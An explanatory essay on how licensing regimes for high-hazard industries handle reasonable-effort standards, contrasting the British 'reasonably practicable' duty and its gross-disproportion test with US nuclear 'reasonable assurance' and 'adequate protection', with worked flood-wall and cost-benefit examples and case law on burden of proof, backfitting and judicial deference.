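# Reasonable-effort standards, regulatory discretion and capture in high-hazard licensing

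## Licences, standards and accountability

A licence is official permission to do something that would otherwise be unlawful. The authority that grants it attaches conditions, and can suspend or withdraw the licence if the holder breaks them. Governments use licences, or similar permits and certificates, to control nuclear power stations, aircraft and offshore oil drilling, where one failure can kill many people. Some conditions require a fixed result, such as keeping radiation doses within a set limit. Many others set a reasonable-effort standard, which the holder meets by making a reasonable effort, even if the intended result does not follow. How much effort is reasonable is usually decided by the regulator, the public body that writes the detailed rules, grants the licences and checks on the firms that hold them.

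Critics of reasonable-effort standards argue that outsiders cannot tell when a firm has broken them. Defenders reply that nobody can write a fixed rule for every hazard in a complicated plant. AI has revived the dispute, because US law places duties on some developers without requiring them to hold a licence.

### From rule to court

Nuclear power in the United States shows every step of licensing. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 opened the field to private companies. It also required the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), then the responsible agency, to write regulations protecting the public from radiation. The Act left much open, as Walker and Wellock (2010) recount in *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009*. The AEC's staff wanted rules strict enough for safety and flexible enough for a technology that was still changing. Nobody yet knew enough to set universal standards for reactors,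 so the agency decided applications case by case. Officials therefore exercise judgement before any company applies, when they choose what the rules will fix and what they will leave for later.

A company that wants to build a reactor now applies to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which took over licensing in 1975. The main document in the application is a safety analysis report. According to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Power Plant Licensing Process*, the report describes the design and site, works through hypothetical accidents and explains the features that would prevent them or lessen their effects. The applicant's engineers make the first judgements, since they choose the data and models.

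NRC staff then decide whether the application contains enough information to review, and compare it with the regulations. They assess matters including the site's geology and hydrology, the plant's likely response to an accident, the company's technical qualifications and its emergency plans, and record their findings in a safety evaluation report. According to the NRC's *Understanding the Licensing Process*, the technical review can end in approval, approval with conditions or denial. No formula determines the outcome. C. Rogers McCullough, who chaired the AEC's panel of outside safety experts, told a congressional committee in 1956 that finding the hazard acceptably low was "a matter of competent judgment". Walker and Wellock write that he attributed this to technical uncertainty and limited operating experience.

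McCullough's panel, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, still reviews applications independently of the staff, though its role is shrinking. The Vanguard USA's *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum* (2026) describes a rule of 17 November 2026 that limits the committee to reviews the NRC thinks the statute requires and to safety issues that are "novel or noteworthy". The rule takes effect on 1 February 2027 unless the NRC receives significant adverse comments.

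Once a plant is running, inspectors check that the licensee operates it in line with the regulations. The NRC defines enforcement as issuing sanctions to licensees who violate them. For some checks, inspectors simply compare the plant's operation with the technical specifications that come with its licence, which, according to the NRC, set safety limits for that particular plant. Broader conditions are harder to check. The Transportation Research Board's *Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries* (2018), by a committee of the US National Academies, observes that general standards can require inspectors to use judgement and to trust the operator's ability and willingness to comply. When an inspector finds a breach, officials still have to decide how serious it is and how to respond.

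Courts review the agency's work last, and judges must decide how closely to examine it. In *Calvert Cliffs' Coordinating Committee v. AEC* (1971), a federal appeals court struck down parts of the AEC's regulations. According to the law firm Morgan Lewis, in *NRC Introduces Major Overhaul of Mandatory Hearings for Reactor Licensing* (2026), the court did so because the regulations treated environmental review as peripheral, although the statute required the agency to build it into licensing. The judges could rule on what the law required the agency to consider without deciding whether any reactor was safe.

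### The three parts of accountability

Because licensing involves judgement at every step, much depends on who can check that judgement. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, Bovens (2007) treats accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a court, a parliament, an audit office or even a journalist. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can question it and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Applied to a licence, this means that an outsider can tell whether the holder met its duty, the holder must explain itself, and failure has consequences. Reasonable-effort standards make the first of these conditions the hardest to meet, because a forum cannot judge the holder's conduct without some standard to judge it by.

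Bovens holds that sanctions can be informal, such as ruinous publicity, and need only be possible. But in his view, publishing information does not make anyone accountable if no particular body examines it. He also separates accountability from consultation, because actors account for their conduct after the fact, while consultation supplies views beforehand.

A recent change to American reactor hearings shows why the timing matters. The Atomic Energy Act requires a hearing on a new reactor even if nobody objects to it. The NRC historically held this "mandatory hearing" late in the process, without public participation, to check that its staff's review was adequate. In June 2026 it moved these hearings to the start (NRC 2026). Morgan Lewis reports that the staff will hold a public meeting about 30 days after accepting an application, with up to three hours of comment and five minutes for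 each speaker. The public can now speak, but the staff will not yet have made a safety finding, so the NRC can no longer use the hearing to test one. On Bovens's definitions, the hearing has changed from accountability to consultation.

Opponents can still bring a legal challenge in a separate "contested" hearing. A rule of 3 November 2026 tightens the schedule for those hearings. The NRC expects all but the simplest to finish within roughly 11 to 13.5 months and the simplest in under six, according to the National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* (2026). The rule does not change the test for who may bring a challenge, but petitioners must now identify the legal requirement their objection is based on.

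### Five kinds of duty

How much an outsider can tell depends heavily on the kind of duty the licence imposes. If a nuclear plant stood beside an estuary, with its emergency generators behind a 5-metre wall, the regulator could word the flood condition in at least five ways.

| Duty | Condition in the licence | What an inspector must establish |
|---|---|---|
| Achieve a fixed result | Keep the generators dry in any flood up to 5 metres | Whether the wall would hold back 5 metres of water |
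| Reduce risk as far as reasonable | Add protection until the next measure would cost grossly more than it is worth | What further measures exist, what they cost and how much risk they remove |
| Make a reasonable effort | Take the care over flooding that a competent operator would take | What the licensee knew and did, and what others in its position do |
| Follow one's own plan | Write a flood plan and carry it out | Whether the site and the records match the plan |
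| Publish a truthful statement | Publish an accurate account of the plant's flood protection | Whether the account matches the facts |

Suppose the licensee hired competent hydrologists, who recommended a 5-metre wall, and built it soundly. Newer records then imply a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of a flood higher than the wall. The plant has 40 years left to run and such a flood would do £5 billion of damage, so the expected loss is 40 × 1/10,000 × £5 billion, or £20 million. Raising the wall by a metre would cost £30 million and remove nearly all of that loss.

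The wall passes the fixed limit but probably fails the duty to reduce risk as far as reasonable. The Transportation Research Board defines "as low as reasonably practicable" as the point at which one can demonstrate that further reduction would cost grossly more than the benefit, and a cost of £30 million for a benefit of £20 million is hard to call grossly more. An ordinary cost-benefit test, which stops where the cost of the next measure equals its benefit, would not require the extra metre. If the metre cost £400 million, most people would not add it under either test. Someone has to decide where between £30 million and £400 million the cost becomes grossly disproportionate.

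Under a reasonable-effort standard, the licensee has a strong case at first, because it took expert advice and followed it. Its case is weaker if it read the new flood records and did nothing about them. Under a duty to follow a plan, the licensee is in breach if the plan required a yearly test of the flood gates and nobody carried it out, however high the wall is. The licensee can also comply while doing little to prevent flooding, if the regulator accepts a plan that requires very little. A duty to publish a truthful statement offers even less protection, because a plant with no wall could comply by saying so, although public attention might then push its owner to build one.

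Regulators use terms that blur these differences. The Transportation Research Board's committee found officials using "performance-based" both for rules that set a result and for rules that require a firm to run a safety management system, that is, to write and follow a plan. Many of the committee's members began their work mistakenly believing that the second kind required particular safety outcomes. The committee instead sorts rules by whether they command a means or an end, and by whether they address one contributor to an accident or the whole problem. A regulator can fix the means by specifying the wall's height and grade of concrete. Inspectors can easily check compliance with such rules, but the rules address the harm less directly and leave a firm little room to use a better method.

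The committee also separates the choice of safety objective from the form of the rule. The estuary regulator could itself work out that 6 metres is as far as it is reasonable to go, and write that into the licence as a fixed limit. An inspector would then need only a tape measure and some knowledge of concrete. The regulator would still have weighed cost and risk, but only once, when it wrote the condition.

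### What "reasonable" can qualify

In American nuclear licensing, "reasonable" refers to how confident the regulator must be. Walker and Wellock describe how the AEC would grant a construction permit before the applicant had final technical data, if the application gave "reasonable assurance" that the plant could operate "without undue risk to the health and safety of the public". This standard does not define how much risk is undue.

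In the radiation rule known as ALARA, "as low as reasonably achievable", the word "reasonably" qualifies how far a licensee must reduce risk. A licensee already below the legal dose limit must go lower where that is reasonable. The British test of what is "reasonably practicable" also concerns how far to reduce risk. The NRC dropped the ALARA wording from its recent rule for advanced reactors. According to Campbell (2026), in *Navigating Nuclear*, the proposed rule included a programme to keep public doses from effluents as low as reasonably achievable. The final version of March 2026 requires a programme to control effluents and monitor the environment, and the agency said that a reference to its general radiation rules was enough.

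In negligence law, "reasonable care" qualifies conduct: what would a reasonable person have done in the same situation?

At the estuary, a licensee can meet one of these standards and fail another. The regulator's own flood model may give it reasonable assurance that the wall will hold back 5 metres, even though a further metre is still worth building. If the licensee guessed the height without any study and happened to guess well, the wall is adequate but the licensee was careless. Even a licensee who hires the best hydrologists may be unable to get a dependable estimate of a once-in-ten-thousand-year flood if local records go back only sixty years. That licensee has taken reasonable care, but a regulator who needs reasonable assurance about such a flood should still refuse the licence.

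### Discretion, delegation, deference and capture

Discretion is the freedom to choose among lawful answers. Regulators have enforcement discretion when they may leave a known or suspected breach unpunished or uncorrected for a time. For example, an inspector finds a cracked flood gate and the agency gives the plant until spring to replace it. Delegation means letting the regulated firm's staff make findings on the regulator's behalf, as when an engineer employed by the licensee certifies the new gate. Deference means that a court accepts an agency's judgement if it falls within a permitted range. For example, judges who would have preferred a 6-metre flood wall may uphold the agency's decision to accept a 5-metre one.

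Regulatory capture occurs when a regulated industry steers regulation away from the public interest and towards its own. A regulator can also favour an industry for other reasons. The AEC had to promote nuclear power as well as police it, and Walker and Wellock conclude that it damaged its credibility on safety by putting its other duties first. But Congress had assigned it those duties, so the conflict alone does not establish capture.

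### Why results are a poor measure of compliance

A regulator has to judge a plant's flood precautions directly, because waiting to see whether the plant floods reveals very little about them. Results are more informative where accidents are common than where they are rare catastrophes. Suppose a poor wall has a 1 in 100 chance each year of letting the water over. Its chance of keeping the water out for ten years is 0.99^10, or about 90%. A wall a hundred times safer has a 99.9% chance. Ten dry years are therefore likely with either wall, and even over forty years the poor one has a 67% chance of a clean record.

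The same difficulty arises in judging whole systems of regulation. The Transportation Research Board warns that a long period without a disaster may persuade a regulator that its rules work when they do not, and that a single disaster may discredit rules that were managing the risk well. Incident data had not revealed the weaknesses in US offshore drilling rules, and many observers presumed the rules were working until April 2010, when the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico, killing 11 workers and releasing millions of barrels of oil. Penalties after an accident are an imperfect remedy, because a firm may not believe it will have one, and bankruptcy limits what it can pay.

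The committee encourages regulators to collect data on near misses, which are more frequent than disasters, but doubts that these data track the risk of a major accident closely enough to support an enforceable limit. Fixed limits still work for things an inspector can measure in advance, such as a wall's height or the radiation dose at the fence, but only after someone has judged what height or dose is safe enough.

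## The British duty to do what is reasonably practicable

British safety law asks the firm that creates a danger to judge how much protection is enough, and to defend that judgement if someone challenges it. The test comes from the death of Joseph Edwards, a timberman at Marine Colliery, who was walking along an underground roadway when part of its side fell and killed him. The rock had a hidden defect. Under the Coal Mines Act 1911, the owner had to make every such roadway secure and could escape liability only by proving that this was not reasonably practicable.

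In *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), Lord Justice Asquith held that "reasonably practicable" was a narrower term than "physically possible". The owner had to weigh the risk against the sacrifice, in money, time or trouble, needed to avert it. It could leave the mine road unsupported only if there was a "gross disproportion" between the two, with the risk insignificant beside the sacrifice. Lord Justice Tucker added that the greater the risk, the less weight cost should carry. The Coal Board lost. According to the case summary in CASCAIDr's *Edwards v National Coal Board* (2017), its officials had never considered whether to support this road, although more than half of the roads already had artificial supports.

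Elliott and Appleby point out in *Legislation and proportionality reckoning with risk* that Asquith acknowledged having too little evidence of the risk or the sacrifice to compare them. The passage on which British regulators rely therefore describes a calculation that nobody made in the case. It also does not specify how large a disproportion must be before it is gross.

### The duty in the 1974 Act

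The Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 applied the phrase to employers generally. They must ensure, "so far as is reasonably practicable", the safety of their employees (section 2) and of other people whom the business may affect, including the public (section 3). The duty applies whether or not the employer needs a licence, and breaching it is a crime. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which enforces the Act, applies the same tests to this wording as to duties to reduce risk "as low as is reasonably practicable". At some high-hazard sites the operator must also submit a safety case, a documented argument with evidence that the activity is safe enough. HSE may reject it if the chosen design leaves risk higher than these tests allow.

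A 1989 European directive obliges employers to ensure their workers' safety, without the qualification "reasonably practicable". According to HSE, the European Commission took the United Kingdom to the European Court of Justice in March 2005, arguing that this phrase made section 2 a defective implementation of the directive. The Court ruled for the United Kingdom on 14 June 2007. According to the WLR Daily's report of *Commission of the European Communities v. United Kingdom* (2007), the Court held that the directive did not require no-fault liability, under which an employer is liable for harm however careful it was. The Commission had therefore not shown that the British wording fell short.

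HSE announced the same day, in *European Court supports UK safety laws* (2007), that the Court had upheld a key element of British law. That was a generous reading, because according to McDonald's *Being reasonable*, the Commission lost by failing to present a clear enough argument or enough evidence. McDonald adds that the Advocate General, who advises the Court, recommended dismissing the case but had reservations about the British clause.

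### Who has to prove it

Under section 40 of the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974, the accused must prove that doing more was not reasonably practicable. In February 1975 an MP asked the government to move this burden to the prosecution. The minister, Harold Walker, refused, saying that defendants would already have considered what was practicable because their duty required it (Hansard, 1975). A firm whose officials never considered the matter, like those of the Coal Board, has little to offer a jury in its defence.

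The House of Lords, then the highest British court, settled how such a trial works in *R v Chargot* (2008). In 2003 a dumper truck tipped over on a construction site and buried its driver, Shaun Riley, under a load of soil. Nobody saw the accident, and investigators never established the cause. They found that Riley was not wearing a seat belt, that the companies had given him neither training nor a helmet, and that nobody had carried out a risk assessment. The law firm CMS, in *R v Chargot*, reports that a jury convicted two companies and a director, and that the judge fined the director £75,000 with £100,000 in costs.

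The defendants argued that the prosecution had to identify particular failures, and that the jurors had to agree on which of them it had proved. The Lords disagreed. According to *House of Lords ruling on the burden on the Prosecution*, an account by the prosecuting barrister's chambers, 9SJS, Lord Hope held that the Act imposes a duty to achieve or prevent a result. The prosecution need only show that the employer exposed someone to a risk, and an injury at work is enough to show this unless the employer answers it. The employer must then prove that it did all that was reasonably practicable. But the Lords required the risk to be material, meaning one that a reasonable person would appreciate and guard against.

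The defendant has to prove on the balance of probabilities that it did what was reasonably practicable, so a jury that cannot decide whether a firm could have done more must convict it, even though it may have done enough. In *R v AH Ltd* (2021), the Court of Appeal recalled how it had justified this burden in *R v Davies* (2003), where a reversing digger had crushed a subcontractor. The court reasoned that employers choose to enter a regulated business and know what precautions they took and why. It added that in the most complicated cases, only the defendant may have the relevant expertise, and that if the prosecution had to prove what the firm should have done, the trial would turn into an examination of the regulator's proposals. Lord Hope approved of *Davies* in *Chargot*. In a passage that the legal blog post *Don't mention rights* (2008) quotes, he contrasted employers, who can be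 expected to have the means of meeting their duty, with a person who may not know that he is carrying drugs.

The court in *Davies* relied partly on the fact that the defendant could not go to prison, but that reason lapsed in 2008, when Parliament introduced sentences of up to two years. In *AH Ltd*, a care-home company and its director, facing trial over a resident who died of burns from scalding bathwater, asked the court to reconsider *Davies*. They argued that HSE has ample powers to investigate and that experts testify for both sides in almost every case. They also pointed out that the prosecution has to prove dangerous driving, even though road accidents injured more than 160,000 people in 2018. The judges refused permission to appeal, mainly because the House of Lords' approval of *Davies* bound them, and did not address these arguments individually.

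### The three bands of risk

Neither *Edwards* nor the 1974 Act sets a maximum level of risk. HSE introduced one in its 1988 Tolerability of Risk framework, which it wrote for nuclear power stations and later generalised in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*. The framework has three bands: "unacceptable", "tolerable" and "broadly acceptable" (UKOPA 2006, slides for a pipeline operators' meeting).

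A firm cannot justify a risk in the top band by the cost of reducing it, so the edge of that band works as a fixed limit. In the middle band, the firm may carry on only if it has reduced the risk as far as is reasonably practicable, so a "tolerable" risk can still be unlawful. In the lowest band, inspectors do not usually press for further reductions, but the statutory duty still applies.

Most decisions within the middle band need no calculation. HSE's inspectors usually compare what a firm does with "relevant good practice", meaning precautions that HSE already accepts as sufficient for that kind of hazard. A firm may not use a cost-benefit analysis to justify departing from good practice unless its alternative is at least as effective. But HSE warns that existing good practice may not cover every risk when a firm is making a major investment in safety or has to submit a safety case, and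 calculation matters most in those cases.

### Putting a number on "gross"

Suppose a measure costing £4 million would cut the yearly chance of an accident that kills 1,000 people by 8 in a million, for 40 years. The expected saving is 1,000 × 0.000008 × 40, or 0.32 lives. At £2 million a life, that is worth £640,000. If a cost is grossly disproportionate only when it exceeds ten times the benefit, the limit is £6.4 million and the firm must install the measure. If the threshold is twice the benefit, the limit is £1.28 million and the firm can refuse.

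The £2 million is an assumption. In its *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist*, HSE values a prevented death at £1,336,800 in 2003 prices. It also lets firms discount benefits at up to 1.5% a year, so that later benefits count for less.

| Value of a life | Expected benefit | Ceiling at 2 times | Ceiling at 10 times | Multiplier needed to compel £4 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| £2 million, no discounting | £640,000 | £1.28 million | £6.4 million | 6.3 |
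| £1,336,800, no discounting | £427,776 | £0.86 million | £4.28 million | 9.4 |
| £1,336,800, discounted at 1.5% | about £320,000 | £0.64 million | £3.2 million | 12.5 |

With HSE's value and a multiplier of ten, the firm must still install the measure, but only by a narrow margin. Discounting removes that obligation. Updating the 2003 figure for inflation could restore it, since any value above about £1.67 million a life would bring the discounted ceiling back over £4 million. Counting injuries could also restore it. In HSE's worked example of a chemical plant explosion that could kill 20 people, injuries add 39% to the value of preventing the deaths. The same proportion here would raise the discounted ceiling to about £4.4 million.

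HSE expects firms to test how much their answer depends on such choices, and notes that some inputs may be uncertain by a factor of three or more. Unless a firm has used the most cautious figures, HSE does not consider a cost that exceeds the ceiling by less than that factor a compelling reason to leave a measure out. A firm that refused to spend £4 million because its ceiling was £3.2 million would probably not persuade an inspector. With a multiplier of two, it would have a much better case, because the cost would be more than six times the discounted ceiling.

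So the multiplier matters more than anything else in the calculation, and no statute fixes it. The firm proposes a figure and has to justify it. HSE can challenge the figure, and a court decides if the dispute gets that far. HSE acknowledges that the courts have given no authoritative guidance on what makes a cost grossly disproportionate, and that it has no formula of its own. Its nuclear directorate started from figures that HSE had put to the 1987 public inquiry into the Sizewell B power station: up to three for risks to workers, two for low risks to the public and ten for high ones. Its directorate for hazardous installations used similar rules of thumb. In the explosion example, HSE thinks a multiplier above ten unlikely, while UKOPA's slides suggest that it is rarely above about 30. For the estuary flood wall, with its £20 million benefit, multipliers of two and ten would give spending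 ceilings of £40 million and £200 million.

These rules of thumb do not settle the 1,000-death case either, because they depend on how high the risk is to begin with, and the case gives only the reduction. The risk to any one neighbour of the plant may be very low, which suggests a factor of two. But HSE also holds that the judgement should reflect the number of people who could die at once, because society is more averse to one accident that kills ten people than to ten accidents that kill one each. That suggests a factor of ten or more. A firm and an inspector who are both conscientious could therefore disagree fivefold about how much the firm must spend.

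Some lawyers doubt that the disproportion has to be gross. Elliott and Appleby note that none of the judges in *Marshall v Gotham*, a House of Lords case of the 1950s, used the phrase, and that three of them preferred an older test under which a cost need only be "disproportionate". In *Baker v Quantum Clothing Group Limited* (2011), a UK Supreme Court case on hearing loss among knitting workers, Lord Mance found for the employers and called gross disproportion "an unjustified gloss on statutory wording", though the two dissenting judges referred to the test. *Baker* was a claim for compensation under an older factories act, so it did not decide the point for prosecutions under the 1974 Act, and HSE still applies the gross test. If Lord Mance is right and a firm need spend no more than the value of the benefits, the £4 million measure costs more than nine times that limit on HSE's undiscounted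 figures.

Elliott and Appleby would go further. They argue that a criminal conviction should require a worse lapse than a compensation claim does, and suggest that criminal courts should value preventing a death at about £0.5 million, a third of the figure the Department for Transport was then using. This would reduce the benefit of the measure to £160,000. But they base the lower value on the assumption that the prosecution must prove the breach beyond reasonable doubt, and under section 40 it does not have to prove that the firm could have done more.

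### Where the test demands more than a fixed limit

A firm that meets a fixed limit can stop there. If the law capped the yearly chance of the 1,000-death accident at 100 in a million, a firm whose plant was already at 20 in a million would not have to reduce it further. Under the reasonably practicable test, with HSE's undiscounted value and a multiplier of ten, the same firm must spend £4 million to bring the chance down to 12 in a million, and then consider the next measure.

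HSE also interprets the test strictly. It disregards whether a particular firm can afford a precaution. Otherwise the employees of a small company could face more danger than those of a large one, as the Court of Appeal explained in *R v Howe* (1999), a sentencing case that Elliott and Appleby cite. A firm also cannot rely on following industry practice, because the whole industry may be doing too little. New technology can make a higher standard reasonably practicable, so a plant that complied when it opened may later fall short even if neither the law nor the plant has changed. If several measures pass the test, the firm must choose the option or combination that leaves the least risk, even if another is much cheaper and almost as good.

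Elliott and Appleby think it is untenable to disregard a public body's means. Parliament sets the health service's budget, and they argue that safety law cannot reasonably demand spending that conflicts with Parliament's decision. HSE says it disregards firms' means because it must give them a level playing field. That does not obviously answer the objection, since a hospital cannot raise its prices or leave the market.

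For old plants the test can be weaker than a fixed limit. HSE accepts that a safety measure may cost more to fit to an existing plant than to design into a new one, and that it brings less benefit if the plant is near the end of its life. With 10 years left instead of 40, the undiscounted benefit of the £4 million measure falls to about £107,000. Even if the firm had to spend up to ten times the benefit, the ceiling would be £1.07 million, so it may lawfully keep running a plant that is more dangerous than a new one could be. If it later decides to keep the plant open for another 30 years, it must repeat the calculation.

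## Reasonable assurance in American nuclear licensing

In American nuclear licensing the central duty falls on the regulator, whereas the British duty falls on the firm, which must show that it did enough. Under section 182a of the Atomic Energy Act, the NRC may not let a reactor run until it finds that operation "will provide adequate protection to the health and safety of the public".

The NRC's regulations use different words, requiring "reasonable assurance" that the plant can run without endangering the public. An appeals court treated the two wordings as interchangeable in 1975, according to *Unresolved Safety Issues in Nuclear Power Plant Licensing*, a 1980 note in the Columbia Journal of Environmental Law. The NRC also uses "undue risk" to mean inadequate protection.

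"Adequate protection" nevertheless concerns how safe a plant must be, while "reasonable assurance" concerns how sure the regulator must be that it is that safe. At the estuary plant, a regulator might call protection adequate if water would reach the generators no more than once in 10,000 years on average. It might claim reasonable assurance if it was 95% confident that the wall achieved this. Neither the Act nor the licensing regulation gives such figures. A lenient regulator could accept more frequent floods, or keep the same target and accept weaker evidence that the wall meets it.

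Detailed technical regulations fill much of this gap. According to the 1980 note, a plant that complies with them is presumed to meet the reasonable assurance standard. An opponent can rebut this presumption only by showing that something peculiar to the plant casts doubt on the rules, and normally cannot challenge the rules themselves in a licensing case. Outsiders can therefore check whether a pump meets the NRC's specification, but they have little chance to question whether a plant built to such specifications is safe enough.

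### A permit before the answers

The Supreme Court considered how much the AEC must know before a reactor's construction starts. The case concerned a reactor at Lagoona Beach, Michigan, about 35 miles from Detroit and 30 from Toledo. In January 1956 the Power Reactor Development Company, a group of utilities led by Detroit Edison, asked the AEC for permission to build a fast breeder there. A fast breeder uses fast neutrons and produces more nuclear fuel than it consumes. Engineers had less experience with this type of reactor than with the water-cooled designs in earlier applications.

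The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards told the AEC in an internal report that it had too little information to give assurance that the reactor could run at this site without danger to the public. It also doubted that the company could settle the open questions on its own timetable. Walker and Wellock recount that in June 1956 the AEC's chairman, Lewis Strauss, told a congressional hearing that he would attend the ground-breaking on 8 August, although his agency was still evaluating the application. The AEC refused to give Michigan's governor a copy of the Advisory Committee's report.

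The AEC's staff recommended a permit because the company had agreed to run tests that would answer the committee's questions. On 2 August the commissioners approved the permit by three votes to one. Commissioner Harold Vance admitted that they were doing "something that we ordinarily would not do", since it might take some time to obtain reasonable assurance. But he thought the chances of resolving everything were very good, and he feared that waiting would delay an important programme. Congress responded in 1957 by requiring public hearings on all reactor applications and publication of the committee's reports on them.

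Three labour unions challenged the permit, but the AEC confirmed it in 1959 after long hearings. It found reasonable assurance, "for the purposes of this provisional construction permit", that a reactor of this general type could operate at the site without undue risk. It also acknowledged that nobody had positively established that such a reactor could run without a credible possibility of releasing significant amounts of radioactive material. It had reasonable assurance only that research would establish, before the plant started up, whether it could. The AEC was thus using "reasonable assurance" partly to express confidence that the question would be settled, even if research might show that the reactor could not meet this standard.

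The AEC put off its definitive safety finding until the company applied for an operating licence, and said it would then demand a higher degree of assurance. The company would have to submit its final design and a full report on the hazards. Even with a licence, it could raise the reactor's power only in steps, with a public hearing at each.

An appeals court set the permit aside in 1960, holding that the AEC had to make the same safety finding before construction as before operation. The Supreme Court restored it in *Power Reactor Development Co. v. International Union* (1961). Justice Brennan wrote for the majority that the AEC's regulation allowed the agency to begin with incomplete information, and that engineers might solve current problems during construction. He added that a congressional committee had heard about the two-step procedure many times and had never suggested changing it.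 The unions did not deny that substantial evidence supported the provisional finding, so the Court did not have to decide how safe the reactor was.

Justice Douglas, joined by Justice Black, thought the Act required the safety finding before construction. Once a company had invested millions, he wrote, the "momentum is on the side of the applicant". He expected pressure from the regulator's pride as well as from the company's wish to recover its money: "No agency wants to be the architect of a 'white elephant.'"

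Brennan answered that the AEC could not legally consider the company's investment when deciding on the operating licence. He said that the company was building at its own risk and that the Court could not assume the AEC would exceed its powers. This settles the question of legal authority, but Douglas was predicting how the AEC would behave, and a legal prohibition is a weak safeguard against a motive that officials need never mention. Investors did take the possibility of refusal seriously, however. In 1954 industry witnesses had complained to Congress that a company might build a reactor and then be denied the right to run it, but Congress left the bill unchanged.

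The reactor, later known as Fermi 1, received an operating licence. In October 1966 a loose piece of metal blocked the flow of coolant and part of the fuel melted, though nobody was hurt. The licence does not prove Douglas right, because the AEC might have granted it even if nobody had yet paid for the plant.

By the 1970s deferral had spread from new designs to problems that many reactors shared. The 1980 note reports that the NRC considered more than a hundred such issues and classed only 17 as "unresolved safety issues". NRC staff could recommend a licence while a shared problem remained open, for example because they expected a solution before the plant started up, or because the problem would not matter until years later. An opponent who wanted a hearing on such a problem had to show that it had special significance for that plant. The note concludes that these practices made a finding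 of reasonable assurance practically impossible to rebut. In *Porter County*, a 1979 case quoted in the note, the judges accepted that the inertia of a finished plant might sometimes have practical force, but they would not turn that into "a presumption of infidelity to duty".

The NRC later adopted a procedure that combines the construction permit with a conditional operating licence. An appeals court upheld it in 1992, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's summary of *Nuclear Info. Resource Serv. v. NRC*. The procedure has the NRC decide more before the money is spent, which meets part of Douglas's objection, but it also limits what the NRC decides once the plant is built.

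### Where cost may count

American nuclear law excludes cost from the most important decision about safety, whereas the British test brings it into almost every one. The courts established this exclusion in a dispute over "backfitting", which means ordering changes to a plant that already has a permit or licence.

The NRC's first backfitting rule, adopted in 1970, allowed it to order changes that would bring substantial additional protection. The presidential commission on the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, found that the rule had not made the NRC consider systematically whether older plants needed improvement. Other critics blamed the NRC's staff for ordering changes that had cost consumers billions of dollars. In 1985 the NRC adopted a new rule, which also required a change to be worth its cost.

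The rule exempted changes needed for a plant to comply with existing requirements or avoid undue risk. But the NRC wrote in its explanation of the rule that the cost test would apply if the agency adopted a new interpretation of undue risk. Cost could therefore influence how much safety counted as adequate.

The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, struck the rule down for that reason in *Union of Concerned Scientists v. U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1987). It read the Act as creating two levels of protection. The NRC must decide what adequate protection requires and impose it on every plant, in both cases without regard to cost. The NRC may, but need not, order improvements beyond that level, and may apply a strict cost-benefit test to them. In 1988 the NRC issued an amended rule that excluded cost from any decision about "ensuring, defining, or redefining adequate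 protection". The same court upheld it the following year, according to ELR's *Union of Concerned Scientists v. NRC* (1989).

In the estuary wall example, a British firm would probably have to add the extra metre, even though it would cost £30 million and bring a benefit of £20 million. An American regulator who thought the existing wall adequate would not order the extra metre, because the cost exceeds the benefit. But if the regulator decided that adequate protection required a 6-metre wall, the firm would have to build one even if it cost £400 million.

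Much therefore depends on where adequate protection ends, which Congress did not define. The judges in the 1987 case conceded that the word "adequate" implies some discretion. Officials may not cite the cost of a measure as a reason to call the existing protection adequate. But officials who worry about cost can still reach that conclusion on technical grounds, and an outsider would struggle to show that cost had influenced them.

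The NRC's internal procedures made such influence harder to detect. Under the manual chapter that accompanied the 1985 rule, a plant's owner could appeal at each stage of a backfitting decision, including the decision that a change was necessary for adequate protection, but the public had no opportunity to comment. The court vacated both the chapter and the rule.

### Why judges defer

Whether a plant provides adequate protection is largely a technical judgement, and courts seldom substitute their own for the NRC's. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, a judge may set aside an agency's decision if it is arbitrary, capricious, an abuse of discretion or contrary to law. A technical finding survives this test if the agency looked at the relevant evidence and explained its decision rationally. Congress assigned the decision to an agency that employs engineers, and judges lack the training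 and staff to repeat the work.

Courts have also deferred to agencies on what a statute means. Brennan did so in 1961, when he gave weight to the AEC's reading of an Act it was putting into operation for the first time. In *Chevron v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1984) the Supreme Court turned this practice into a general rule. Judges had to accept an agency's permissible interpretation of an ambiguous statute, even if they preferred another.

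In June 2024, the Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*. Judges must now decide for themselves what a statute means, though they may still give weight to an interpretation an agency adopted early and has held consistently. The NRC can no longer win an argument about the meaning of the Atomic Energy Act merely by showing that its reading is reasonable.

The change matters less for technical findings, because *Loper Bright* kept deferential review of facts and policy choices. The Court also recognised that Congress sometimes uses a broad term to give an agency discretion, and "adequate protection" appears to be such a term. A court would now decide for itself whether the NRC may consider cost when applying that standard, but it would probably still let the NRC decide whether a given cooling system meets it.

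Under *Loper Bright*, a court's reliance on *Chevron* is not enough reason to reopen an old case. The 1987 ruling on cost does not need this protection, because the D.C. Circuit treated the issue as a pure question of law and did not defer to the NRC's view.

### A list of hospitals

Before the Three Mile Island accident, Congress and the NRC had concentrated on plant design. In August 1980 the NRC adopted a rule on emergency planning beyond the plant site. Under the rule, it would license a reactor only with reasonable assurance that "adequate protective measures can and will be taken" in a radiological emergency. One of the rule's standards for emergency plans called for medical arrangements for "contaminated injured individuals".

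At San Onofre, a nuclear plant in southern California, the owners had made no specific medical plans for the public and proposed to arrange treatment after an accident. In May 1982 a licensing board, the NRC panel that hears such cases, allowed the plant to run at full power on condition that the owners made proper arrangements within six months. An appeal board disagreed. It thought the rule covered only people who had both radioactive material on or in their bodies and some other injury.

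The NRC's commissioners then issued a ruling that applied to all plants. They agreed with the licensing board that the rule protected members of the public who had received dangerous doses of radiation, but held that a plant could satisfy it by listing local or regional hospitals that could treat them. They reasoned that radiation injuries rarely need emergency care, so officials would have time to arrange treatment. The licensing board took this to mean that it could not ask whether the listed hospitals would be adequate.

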